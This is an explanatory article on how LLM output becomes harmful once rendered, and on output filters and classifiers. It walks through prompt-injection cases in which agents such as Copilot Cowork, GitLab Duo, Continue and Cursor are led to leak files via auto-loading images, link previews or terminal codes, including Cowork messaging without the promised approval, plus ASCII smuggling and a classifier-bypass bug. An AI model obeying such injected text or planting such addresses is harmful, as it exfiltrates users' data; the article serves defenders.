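# Checking AI output that becomes harmful only when it is displayed

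## How a model's text becomes a link, an image or a running page

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer in text. Before a reader sees that text, software usually converts it into a formatted page, a clickable link, a picture that loads by itself, or a small program that runs in a browser window. This conversion is called rendering, and the software that does it is the renderer. A renderer may be a chat window, a browser, a mail program or a terminal (a window for typed commands). Each place where rendering happens is called a surface.

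Rendering matters for security because text that is harmless to read can cause harm when it is displayed. Many operators check a model's output before it reaches anyone. The simplest check is a text filter, a program that evaluates the output as a string without rendering it. Render-aware monitoring also examines what the output becomes where it is displayed. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of what happens between the model and the screen.

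### One line of Markdown, from token to eye

Suppose a public library runs a chat assistant on its website, and a visitor asks what the library's logo looks like. The model answers with a single line:

```
![Library logo](/logo.png)
```

This is Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images that most chat programs convert for display. The exclamation mark indicates an image, the square brackets hold its description, and the parentheses hold its address. The address is short because the file is on the library's own site, but the parentheses could also hold a full address on any server.

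The model produces those 26 characters as tokens rather than one at a time. Tokens are units of text, often parts of words, and each is represented by a number that identifies an entry in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces. One model's vocabulary may have a single entry for the opening exclamation mark and bracket, while another model needs two. At this stage, the output is a list of integers and, strictly speaking, contains no text, address or image.

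A decoder then looks up each token's number and joins the resulting pieces into a string of characters. One token can cover a whole word, while a rare character can take several tokens. Unicode, the standard for digital text, gives every character a number called a code point, such as 33 for the exclamation mark and 76 for the capital L. A program can search the string, store it or compare it with a list of forbidden words, and most text filters run at this stage. Unicode also includes invisible characters and characters that look the same but have different code points, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", so two strings can look identical on screen but contain different code points.

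The Markdown parser then recognises the pattern of punctuation, discards the punctuation, and records an image with a description and an address. This turns "/logo.png" from ordinary text into the image's address. Whether this happens depends on the software reading the line. A plain text box would show the same line as punctuation and letters, and one Markdown parser can treat a slightly malformed line as an image while another does not.

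The chat program usually passes the result on as HTML, the language of web pages, in which tags in angle brackets tell a browser what to do:

```
<img src="/logo.png" alt="Library logo">
```

HTML has tags for links, images, forms and scripts, and Markdown in its original form allows raw HTML in the text. A chat program that allows raw HTML lets the model use any of these tags. Many programs therefore run a sanitiser, which removes or disables dangerous markup before display.

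The browser completes the address with the name of the library's site and requests the file without anyone clicking. The server can log this request, which makes automatic image loading a way to leak private data. The server then returns a picture that the model didn't write. Whoever controls the server chooses the file and can replace it at any time, so studying the 26 characters can't establish what the picture shows.

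Layout gives everything a position and a size. This matters little for a single logo, but when text runs to several lines, layout places characters that are far apart in the string directly above one another, in an arrangement that may change with the width of the window. Fonts then supply the shape of each character. The logo needs a font only if its file fails to load, in which case most browsers show the description instead. Columns of characters that line up in a fixed-width font drift out of line in most others. Finally, the browser rasterises the page, which means it computes a colour for every pixel. It is certain whether a letter stands out from its background only after this step.

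The last stage happens outside the computer. The visitor recognises a logo in the pixels, or points a phone at the screen and the camera software scans for patterns it can decode.

In *A New Era in LLM Security*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied part of this path in OpenAI's GPT-4 system. They separate an action, which is processing inside one component, from an interaction, which passes information between two. Writing the image line is an action. Passing it to the frontend, the part of the product that the user sees, is an interaction, and each step needs its own constraint. OpenAI had constrained both steps, but the researchers got past both sets of constraints and reported the flaws to the company. In one case, the frontend displayed an explicit picture because the model had written a link to it. A filter looking for explicit words might have found none, since the explicit content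 was on someone else's server. The findings concern one product at one date, but the division into steps fits any chat program.

### How meaning arrives late

The logo shows the most familiar way an output can gain an effect it lacked as a string, which is that the renderer acts on it by loading a picture, making a phrase clickable, or running a program. The classic danger is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser as though it belonged to the site they are visiting. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, cites a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked the model's input but failed to clean its output, which resulted in XSS.

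Letters, block characters or emoji arranged in a grid can also form a picture. ASCII art is the oldest kind, and a QR code can be made the same way. The renderer displays the characters as it would any other text, and each character is harmless on its own. The picture depends on the line breaks, font and spacing, and only a person or camera viewing the displayed text can recognise what it shows.

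Display can also hide characters that are present in the text. An ordinary link shows the reader its label but not the address behind it. Terminals can hide more, because they act on control characters that change colours and move the cursor. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* describes how command-line programs that print model output without handling those characters can end up with hidden text on the screen. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) shows the same effect in replies from the external tools that a model calls. Some Unicode characters are invisible wherever they are displayed, and HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, warns that instructions written in them can pass a human reviewer unseen. A model that later receives the text still gets every character, including those the reviewer could not see.

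How much a text filter can detect depends on the type of output. Invisible characters are in the string, so the filter can read them even though the reader can't see them. Scripts and image addresses are also in the string, but the content an address will load is not. For a picture made of text characters, the string contains every character but no description of what the picture shows.

### Who is behind a dangerous output

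Sometimes the user causes the harmful output. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a user who asks a chat-like database tool to delete every table. In another of its scenarios, someone crafts a prompt that makes a web application return a script, which then runs in a victim's browser. A user who attacks only their own screen mostly harms themselves, so the danger is greater when an application stores the output, shares it or mails it to others. A user may also just want content that the rules forbid, and ask for it in a form that the filter does not recognise.

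The culprit can be a third party whom the user never meets. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. This works because of how models take in text. The operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved document all reach the model as one stream of tokens, and, as HackerDNA explains, nothing in the stream marks which part has the right to give orders. OWASP gives the example of a tool that summarises websites: a page contains an injected instruction, and the model collects sensitive content from the conversation and sends it to the attacker's server. The user asked for a summary and did nothing wrong. (OWASP's own use of the term is wider. By the definition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited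 Incidents*, a legitimate user's input counts too if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Specialists often call the hidden kind "indirect".)

Model output can cause harm even when nobody has manipulated the model. A model may invent the name of a software package, and a developer who trusts the answer may go looking for it. HackerDNA notes that attackers register plausible invented names in advance, so the developer may install malware. A similar accident can happen when output is displayed. A model asked to explain how web pages work may appropriately include a short sample script, and a poorly built chat program may run the script instead of showing it.

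The same string can come from any of these origins, so a check on the output should not depend on guessing intent. When the model makes a mistake, the prompt may be harmless, which leaves an input filter with nothing to catch. MITRE warns that developers rely on input filters and on alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended, and overestimate how well both work.

### What the OWASP rule covers

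OWASP calls the general flaw improper output handling, defined in 2025 as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before other components and systems receive them. OWASP distinguishes this from overreliance, in which people depend too much on the accuracy of what a model tells them. Its main rule is to "treat the model as any other user, adopting a zero-trust approach". A website should prevent a model's answer from running as code, just as it does with a stranger's comment. MITRE says that output from a generative model "cannot be trusted" and should therefore operate in a space without privileges.

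OWASP's advice begins with encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning with harmless stand-ins. The right encoding depends on where the text is going, because angle brackets are dangerous in HTML and quotation marks in a database query. If the library encoded its assistant's whole answer as plain text, no script in it could run, but the visitor would see markup instead of a logo. Chat programs that display formatting have to let some markup through, so they need further limits. OWASP recommends a strict content security policy (CSP), which restricts where the browser may load a web page's images, scripts and other content from.

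Much of this is old web security. MITRE discourages using its own entry to label real vulnerabilities, because the root cause is often a well-known weakness, such as a failure to encode output, with model output in place of an attacker's direct input. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats models as intermediaries that carry long-standing web flaws between server and browser. Web developers have decades of practice handling these flaws in links, images and scripts, but that experience helps much less with character pictures. Encoding stops text from acting as code without changing how it looks, so a picture made of letters comes through intact. Every component has handled the text correctly, and any harm begins with the person or phone viewing the screen.

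OWASP (2026) published a newer edition of the list in early August 2026. Improper output handling is still on it, as LLM10:2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, it fell from fifth place to tenth, further than any other entry, while its scope grew. The entry now explicitly covers terminals that act on control sequences and renderers that fetch outside resources automatically. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter from data on 6,639 incidents with enough detail to classify. Invicti attributes the fall to the greater urgency of the entries above it, while HackerDNA attributes it to developers already knowing how to fix the problem. HackerDNA's explanation is fair for markup but doubtful for pictures made of characters. Whatever the reason for the fall, an entry's rank on a general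 list is weak evidence of the risk in a particular chat window.

The risk's number depends on the edition of the list. It was LLM02 in 2024, under the name "insecure output handling", and became LLM05 in 2025. In the 2026 edition, LLM05 is data and model poisoning, so "LLM05" without a year is ambiguous. The 2025 and 2026 editions both remain in use, and Singh and colleagues still worked from the 2025 list in their September 2026 survey.

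Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's advice on prompt injection is now to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. For displayed output, this means adding a check or a limit somewhere between the model generating the text and the reader seeing it. Some checks can work on the text, while others need the rendered result.

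## Listing every place where the output is displayed

The right check depends on where the text is displayed, so an operator first needs a list of those places. Suppose the library's assistant does well on the website. Staff then connect it to the workplace messaging app Slack, let it email reading lists to members, and give a technician a command-line version. Four different programs may now display the same answer, and a line that does nothing in one may make another send a request to an outside server.

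### Drawing up the inventory

The best way to make the list is to start at the model and trace where its output goes. Some goes to the apps where people talk to the assistant, and some goes through tools that send emails, post messages or create files. Chat histories, shared pages and logs store answers and display them again later. Users can also export or copy text into programs the operator may never have heard of.

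Output that an agent sends through its tools is easy to miss. In May 2026 the security company PromptArmor described a leak in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that can read a user's files and send messages across Microsoft 365. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Microsoft's documentation said the agent would ask before sending an email or posting in Teams, but it sent messages to the user's own account without approval. Those messages could contain external images. When the user opened a message, the images loaded and sent an attacker download links for the user's files. The attack worked in all five trials. Cowork's own window never showed the content of the messages, so a check there would have found nothing. PromptArmor attributes the problem to the system's design rather than to a single bug, and does not report a fix. PromptArmor's guide for administrators,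 *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork*, lists the agent's inputs and outputs by channel, which is a sensible way to begin an inventory.

For each surface, the operator records five things. The first is the notation the surface interprets, such as Markdown, HTML, a language for formulas or diagrams, or terminal control codes. "Plain text" is seldom a complete entry, because many messaging apps turn a bare web address into a link.

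The entry for each surface next lists what the surface does without a click and what it does after one. Loading images when the reader opens an email counts as an action without a click, since the reader chose only to read. Some entries also need to state a condition. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. For other addresses, the user may see a warning first.

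The fourth entry is the account and network used for each action. A company firewall on the reader's network may stop a request from the reader's browser, but it can't stop one from a messaging company's servers because that request doesn't pass through the reader's network.

The last entry records who controls the surface's code and can therefore repair it. An operator who doesn't control the code depends on the vendor agreeing that there is a problem. Willison's running list, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, includes a November 2025 case in which Google classed image-based leaks from its Antigravity code editor as intended behaviour. However, Google's page for bug reporters listed data exfiltration among the known issues the company was working to fix.

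Documentation gives the defaults, but a test is more reliable. The operator can put a harmless page on its own server, display the page's address in each place where the output appears, and read the server's log. The log shows whether anything requested the page before anyone clicked the address, and often which program did so.

The table gives typical entries. A working inventory would name the product and version in each row, because two mail programs or two terminals can differ in every column.

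| Surface | Notation | Without a click | After a click | Account and network | Who controls the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window, answer still arriving | Unfinished Markdown, sometimes HTML | May load images before clean-up has run | Opens links | Reader's login, browser and network | Operator or chat vendor |
| Chat window, answer complete | Markdown, formulas, diagrams, sometimes HTML previews | Loads the images that the sanitiser and CSP allow | Opens links, may start a preview | Reader's login, browser and network | Operator or chat vendor |
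| Shared-conversation page | Usually the chat's notation, perhaps with different limits | May load images for every visitor | Opens links | Visitor's browser and network, perhaps without a login | Chat vendor |
| Code editor | Markdown, diagrams | May load images | Opens links, applies suggested edits | Developer's computer, with access to project files | Makers of the editor and its extensions |
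| Messaging app | The app's own markup, bare web addresses | May fetch a link preview | Opens the link | Often the app company's servers for previews, the reader's device for clicks | App company; the bot's developer may control previews |
| Email | HTML | May load outside images when the reader opens the message | Opens links and attachments | Recipient's mail account and network, sometimes the mail provider's servers | Maker of the recipient's mail program |
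| Exported document | Word-processor, PDF or spreadsheet format | May fetch linked images or calculate formulas | Opens links | The account and network of whoever opens the file | Maker of the program that opens it |
| Terminal | Control codes, sometimes links | Changes the screen; in some terminals, alters the clipboard or sends a request | Opens links where the terminal supports them | The logged-in user's computer and rights | Terminal's maker; the tool's developer controls what it prints |

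The chat window has two rows because most chat programs display an answer while the model is still writing it. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw that the data-security company found in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. Copilot wrapped its answers so that the browser would treat any markup as text, but only after the model had finished writing. Until then the browser treated the markup as live, so an image could send its request before the answer was wrapped. Anyone who inspected the finished answer would have seen a correctly disabled image. Microsoft has fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-42824).

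GitLab Duo, an assistant for software developers, had a related problem a year earlier. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how Duo converted its answer to HTML line by line, before each line could be identified as part of a code sample or part of the page. Duo ran a sanitiser, but its default settings allowed images. GitLab's repair blocks images and forms that point to outside sites. The two cases need different entries in the inventory because Copilot's clean-up came too late, while Duo's sanitiser allowed too much.

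Shared pages and exported documents also extend the audience. Someone who opens a shared conversation took no part in it and may not know that a model wrote the text. An exported file may be opened in software that the operator can't choose or update, so the operator's last chance to remove harmful content is when the file is exported.

### When a messaging app opens the link first

Messaging apps often show a title and a small picture beneath a link. To get them, the app requests the linked page, which developers call unfurling. Unfurling can leak private information when a model, rather than a person, chooses the link, because an address can carry data. An injected instruction can lead the model to write an address on an attacker's server with private information attached, and the app then sends that information to the attacker when it requests the page.

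In August 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described the problem on his blog, Embrace The Red. His post, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, reported that Slack's servers fetched every link in messages from users and apps by default. The sending program could prevent this by attaching two settings to its message, one for links and one for media. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who has followed such attacks for years but hadn't thought about this route before, linked to the post and noted that Discord fetches previews too.

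Anthropic published a Slack connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools, that left link previews on. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* shows how this could leak data even when users took precautions. An administrator could restrict the connector to a single private channel and conclude that the agent could safely post there unsupervised. The message would stay in the channel, but Slack's servers would request the link inside it to generate the preview, which would send the data outside the company.

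Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the connector two days later. According to Embrace The Red, it was unclear whether the two events were related. Anthropic did not plan to patch the connector, which people were still downloading more than 14,000 times a week. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from the security firm VulnCheck; Rehberger estimated 7.5. The severity depends on whether the agent can access private data and also reads material from strangers. Anyone still running the connector has to either add the two settings to its code or replace the connector.

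In 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that newer agents had the same problem, and that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people use through messaging apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. A line in OpenClaw's configuration file turns previews off, and PromptArmor says its test site will then receive no data. PromptArmor recommends that messaging apps offer control over previews, ideally for each channel, and that agent developers use it or pass the choice on to their users. These findings are researchers' demonstrations rather than reports of thefts. I would turn previews off for every message a model writes without waiting for better evidence, because users would lose only a few thumbnails.

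 That default suits almost every assistant.

### What a terminal does with text

Terminals receive control characters, also called control codes or escape codes, in the same stream as the text. A terminal acts on these codes whether a programmer put them there or they arrived inside a model's answer.

MITRE's *CWE-150*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, lists effects including coloured text, a cleared screen and a fake prompt for user input. In some terminals, codes can run commands. Security researchers have known about the weakness since at least 1994, and in April 2026 MITRE added guidance on language models to the entry.

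The effects vary between terminals. When Rehberger tested model output in December 2024, Apple's Terminal did not support clickable links. The terminal inside the editor Visual Studio Code did, but it asked the user before opening one. Embrace The Red showed that displayed text could make Apple's Terminal look up a web address, which leaked information without a click. That flaw was still unfixed at the time of the test.

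Warp, another terminal, let displayed text read or replace the clipboard without asking the user. *When Terminal Output Owns Your Clipboard* (Pelaseyed, 2026) points out that this could leak a password the user had just copied. Warp fixed this in May 2026 with a setting that denies such access by default.

The general fix belongs in the program that prints the model's answer. MITRE advises developers to strip or neutralise control codes before the text reaches the terminal, for example by allowing only printable characters and the necessary spaces and line breaks. It rates this as highly effective. It rates removing the codes from a model's vocabulary as only slightly helpful, because a model might still assemble a code from several tokens. Embrace The Red prefers to print the codes as visible characters, which makes the output less tidy but shows the user that the text contained something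 odd.

### The overlooked panel in Continue

Continue is an open-source assistant that answers questions in a chat panel inside Visual Studio Code. The panel displayed Markdown, including images from outside servers. The security firm VerSprite found that instructions hidden in a code file could make the model write an image address containing private data, and the panel then requested that address automatically. The developer only had to ask the assistant to analyse the file. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* also describes a version of the attack that began on a web page and could leak the contents of a local file of settings and passwords.

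In the web version, Continue asked for permission before fetching the page because its builders had treated the fetching tool as a connection to the outside world. The chat panel could also contact any server, but it loaded images without asking. An inventory with a "without a click" column would have listed the two together.

VerSprite confirmed the flaw in release 1.0.24 and pre-release 1.1.79, and reported it on 20 August 2025. Continue's developers released a fix the next day, in pre-release 1.1.80. VerSprite tested that version and found that it prompts the user before loading external images and restricts access to certain files.

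### How an inventory goes out of date

A new client can reintroduce a flaw that the vendor has already fixed in another. In December 2023, OpenAI added a check to ChatGPT that decided whether an address was safe to display, but only the web version used it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and new apps for macOS and Android shipped in 2024 with the same flaw, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Each client had to call the check itself, so developers could leave it out of any new client. By then ChatGPT also had a memory that lasted between conversations, so a single injected instruction could keep leaking what the user typed in later chats. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024. Anthropic fixed an image-loading leak in Claude's iPhone app the same year, according to a note on Willison's blog (2024).

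A software library can add a capability that nobody put on the list. The code editor Cursor used a library called Mermaid to draw diagrams from text. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes how Rehberger found that a diagram could include an outside image, which loaded in the chat box. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54132* (2025) lists version 1.3 as the fix, but that fix was incomplete. A second advisory, CVELogic's *CVE-2025-61589*, covers further cases in versions up to 1.6, which Cursor fixed in version 1.7. A list entry for "Markdown" alone would have missed the diagrams both times.

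Text written in one program may also be displayed in another that handles it differently. Mattermost, a messaging system for organisations, has a command-line tool for administrators. Posts shown through that tool could put fake prompts on an administrator's screen or change the clipboard, according to the advisory for CVE-2026-3108 in GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database. An attacker needed access only to a channel that an administrator might read in the terminal. Mattermost has fixed the flaw.

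A fix can miss some of the places where output is displayed, as happened with GitHub's command-line tool. In May 2026, version 2.92.0 blocked control codes in one command for viewing logs, as OSV's *CVE-2026-45803* (2026) records. Twelve weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2026-64654* (2026) reported the same weakness in commands that print release notes, code-change requests and the content of AI agents' tasks, among other things, which version 2.97.0 fixed. Some Red Hat products contain the same GitHub code but never run the tool or display its output in a terminal, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64654* lists them as unaffected.

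## What a filter that reads only the text can catch

GitHub had to repair its tool twice because many of its commands print text from outside sources. A text filter can avoid such repetition. The library's assistant writes one string, and one program can check it before the website, Slack, the mail program and the terminal each handle it differently. The drawback is that the filter checks the text before any renderer has turned it into what people will see.

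### Word lists and patterns

The simplest filters search the text for forbidden words. Filters that match patterns can catch a whole class of strings, such as any web address outside the library's own site. Patterns can also account for a little context, for example by forbidding one word unless another immediately follows it.

A filter that reads only the text applies its rules without error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that a very simple machine can determine whether a string contains a banned phrase, in as many steps as the string has characters. The filter's mistakes come from the rules themselves. If it bans the word "poison", it will block an answer that mentions poison in an Agatha Christie novel and let through a dangerous answer that uses a different word.

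When a chat window displays an answer as the model writes it, a forbidden phrase can arrive in pieces. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a filter that holds back the piece that would complete a forbidden pattern. For a narrow set of declared rules, this gives exactly the same result as waiting for the whole answer. The method suits markup, since a Markdown image normally can't load until its address is complete. It can't handle paraphrase or context, which require a trained classifier.

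### Classifiers that read finished and unfinished answers

A classifier is a model trained to estimate whether a text belongs to a category, such as "harmful". It can detect a forbidden subject even when none of the words are on a blocklist, but it misses some harmful texts and flags some harmless ones.

Many classifiers read the answer only when it is finished, which gives them the most context. That is too late if the chat window has already displayed the text. Copilot's clean-up had this problem in the SearchLeak flaw, where an image request could go out before the answer was complete. The operator can hold the answer back until the classifier has checked it, but then the user sees an empty window while waiting.

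The alternative is to score the answer while the model writes it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each new token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial, so the surrounding software can intervene before the answer is finished. *PGuard* (2026) builds the check into the model. The computation that predicts the next token also produces risk scores for the text so far, and the system flags the answer when the score for any kind of harm reaches a set threshold. Operators can send flagged content to a slower model that reasons about it.

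*SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning to judge, so checking them one at a time produces unstable verdicts and many false alarms. Its system collects text until a sentence is complete, checks the sentence and then releases it. This is a sensible compromise for prose, but markup and character pictures don't come in sentences, so a filter of this kind needs another rule for when to check them.

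### Anthropic's classifiers in numbers

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published unusually full measurements of a streaming classifier it built to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The classifier is aimed particularly at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first version. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, from which a language model generates training examples. One classifier read the user's prompt and another scored the answer after every token. For an answer with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the output classifier learned to estimate

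*p*(the whole answer is harmful | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ)

for every *k* up to *n*. In other words, it predicted from each opening stretch how the whole answer would turn out, and the system stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold. In automated tests on chemical weapons, Claude with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The system refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

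During human testing of an earlier prototype, one tester seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The classifier had flagged the answers, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through. This matters for anyone who displays streamed text, because 128 tokens leave plenty of room for an image that loads by itself; the Markdown for the library's logo is only 26 characters long.

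*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's current design. Testers had got past the older output classifier with answers that made sense only alongside the question, so the new "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the conversation before it. This roughly halved the rate of high-risk attacks per attempt but required 50% more computing power.

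To reduce the computation required, the researchers added a linear probe, a small formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally while writing. They estimate that for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed when the researchers had tuned it to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats.

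In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares the four designs the researchers tested. An attack is "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

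| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (older design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in about 198,000 | 0.050% |

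The saving in compute is large and clear. The gain in robustness over the exchange classifier is less certain, because one discovery against one system and two against the other are too few to rank them. The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It includes justified refusals, so the false refusal rate on that traffic is at most 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured 0.073% for the older design themselves, which makes the improvement much smaller.

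None of these figures measures how well the system would catch a leaking image address or a picture made of characters. The training method also suggests the system is better suited to longer passages, because it averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't stop an answer. Weapon instructions run for paragraphs, but a dangerous address may take up a single line, so a plain pattern is better for catching addresses.

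### Why the same text can be safe in one place and harmful in another

The exchange classifier works better because it has information that the answer alone lacks. A filter that checks displayed output by reading only the text lacks even more information. What appears on screen, *R*(*x*, *s*), is a function of both the text *x* and its surroundings *s*: the fonts, the width of the window, the code of the program that displays the answer, and whatever remote servers send.

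A text filter's output depends only on the text. If the same text is harmless when displayed in one context and harmful in another, the filter classifies it the same way in both and is wrong in one. Better training can't fix this because the input doesn't include the context. An operator can supply some of that information in advance, for example by building the filter for one particular chat window.

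How much this matters depends on where the meaning of an output lies:

- Parsing the text can recover the meaning. Links, image addresses, scripts, terminal codes and invisible characters belong here.
- The meaning can be in the text but depend on its layout in two dimensions, as it does in a character picture.
- The meaning can be absent from the text, as with the contents of a remote image or the page behind a link.

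Text filters work best when parsing the text is enough to find the harm. The filter has to parse the text the same way the display surface will, so an operator with several surfaces may need several parsers. In a stricter design, the filter rewrites the answer in one standard form and releases only that version, which leaves little for the surface to interpret differently.

### Microsoft and the invisible characters

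Invisible characters need an extra step before any matching, as a finding from Microsoft shows. To detect prompt injections in email, researchers for the company's security product, Defender for Office 365, wrote a signature, or detection rule, that flagged messages containing characters from Unicode's Tags block. This is a largely abandoned set of code points that most programs don't display. Security researchers call hiding instructions in such characters ASCII smuggling.

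The first version of the signature flagged every message containing an invisible Unicode tag character, which caused repeated false alarms on legitimate mail. Those messages all contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales, which Unicode encodes as a base flag followed by tag characters. Once the signature excluded these flags, most remaining matches came from security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers testing or forwarding such text. These matches provided a steady baseline against which abuse would stand out.

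The signature matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and fell almost to zero at weekends, a pattern typical of scheduled bulk mailing. By late March weekday volume had dropped by about 80%, and heavy use of the technique ended after 15 May.

The researchers had built the rule to find hidden instructions to AI systems, but the messages they sampled contained none. The messages were phishing emails offering business loans, with invisible characters inside words such as "funding". The word looks normal to a reader, but a filter that searches for the exact word finds no match, and a classifier may receive a string of unfamiliar tokens instead of a familiar one. About 96% of the matched messages came from finance-themed domains. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform,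 which told Microsoft that its own checks give the same result with or without the invisible characters.

Microsoft advises developers to "normalize before you match", which means removing or converting invisible characters before checking the text with any word list, pattern or classifier. The same step protects an AI assistant that reads the mail. Tag characters are so rare in ordinary messages that their presence is also a useful warning, as long as the filter makes an exception for flag emoji.

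Normalisation can damage legitimate text. Deleting every tag character would turn the Welsh flag emoji into a plain black flag, and deleting every invisible character would remove the one that Persian spelling uses to keep certain letters apart. An operator can avoid this damage by normalising only the copy that the filter reads, but any model that later receives the original will still get its hidden characters. Text bound for another model therefore needs cleaning too, with exceptions for known legitimate uses.

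The attack gained the senders little against Defender, because layers that did not depend on the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages, according to Microsoft. These layers included the reputations of senders, network addresses and links, authentication checks, and trained spam classifiers. Defender can also read a picture of the message with OCR. The figure is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a chat operator shouldn't expect the same protection, because every answer comes from the operator's own model and there is no outside sender to look up. With fewer other layers, the operator depends more on normalisation.

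### Could a strong model picture the layout?

Normalisation doesn't help a filter detect a picture made of ordinary, visible characters. But the string contains all of those characters and the line breaks, so if the font is fixed-width and no line wraps, counting gives each character's row and column. A strong enough model might therefore work out the picture from the text without drawing it, and a text filter built on such a model would be enough to catch it.

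In principle, a neural network can evidently read a two-dimensional pattern from a flat sequence. In *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions*, Yoda, Kawamoto and Kera (2025) trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 500,000 QR codes, each given as one long row of ones and zeros. On new codes, it recovered the exact text more than 93% of the time on average, and it could read some damaged codes that ordinary software could not.

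However, the conditions were favourable. The codes were small, and all those in a given training set shared one mask, a pattern laid over a QR code's data to balance dark and light squares. When the mask varied, as it does in practice, average success fell to 68.3%. That drop looks fixable, because a separate network could identify the mask almost perfectly. A bigger limitation for a filter is that the network was given a clean grid and never had to find a code in the middle of an answer. Some of its errors were also very small, such as reading "dtv2009.gov" as "dtv2008.gov". A security check with that error would approve or block the wrong site.

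General-purpose models have done much worse at this task. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 3,526 drawings made of characters, with four descriptions to choose from for each. People scored 98.33%. GPT-5 did best of the models that read the drawings as text but was still far behind people. It scored 87.81% when it received the drawings as images. A small open model came fifth on the text version with only 35.66%, where guessing gives 25%.

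Jia and colleagues suspect that tokenisation is the cause. A tokeniser joins neighbouring characters along a line, which breaks up the vertical alignment that a drawing depends on. Reading from text worked best on short drawings, where the revealing characters are often side by side, and became less reliable as the drawings grew.

The gap between text and image accuracy varies by model. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on 5,135 drawings from a public archive. GPT-5-mini identified about 62% from text and 77% from images, but the older GPT-4o identified 75% and 77%. These scores may overstate how well the models read layout, because ASCII art is in their training data and a model can recognise a well-known drawing without reconstructing its layout. Memory is less likely to explain the results of *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*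 (2026), where most models answered spatial questions more accurately from a text diagram than from a description in words. They do extract some layout from text, although the diagrams they drew themselves showed only 12–50% of the relations correctly.

In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) tested whether models could read ASCII lettering without relying on memory, using 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 styles. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other models tested read essentially none of the strings completely. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with answers that were 39% similar to the correct string when it read the text and 55% when it read an image. A filter doesn't need a complete match, since a few letters may be enough to raise suspicion. But the models also failed on images, so showing a model the picture doesn't guarantee that it can read the string.

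Newer models have replaced all of these, and Jia and colleagues found gains of more than ten percentage points in one year among the leading commercial models. It would be unwise to base a defence on models being unable to read layout from text, or to assume, without testing them, that the latest ones can.

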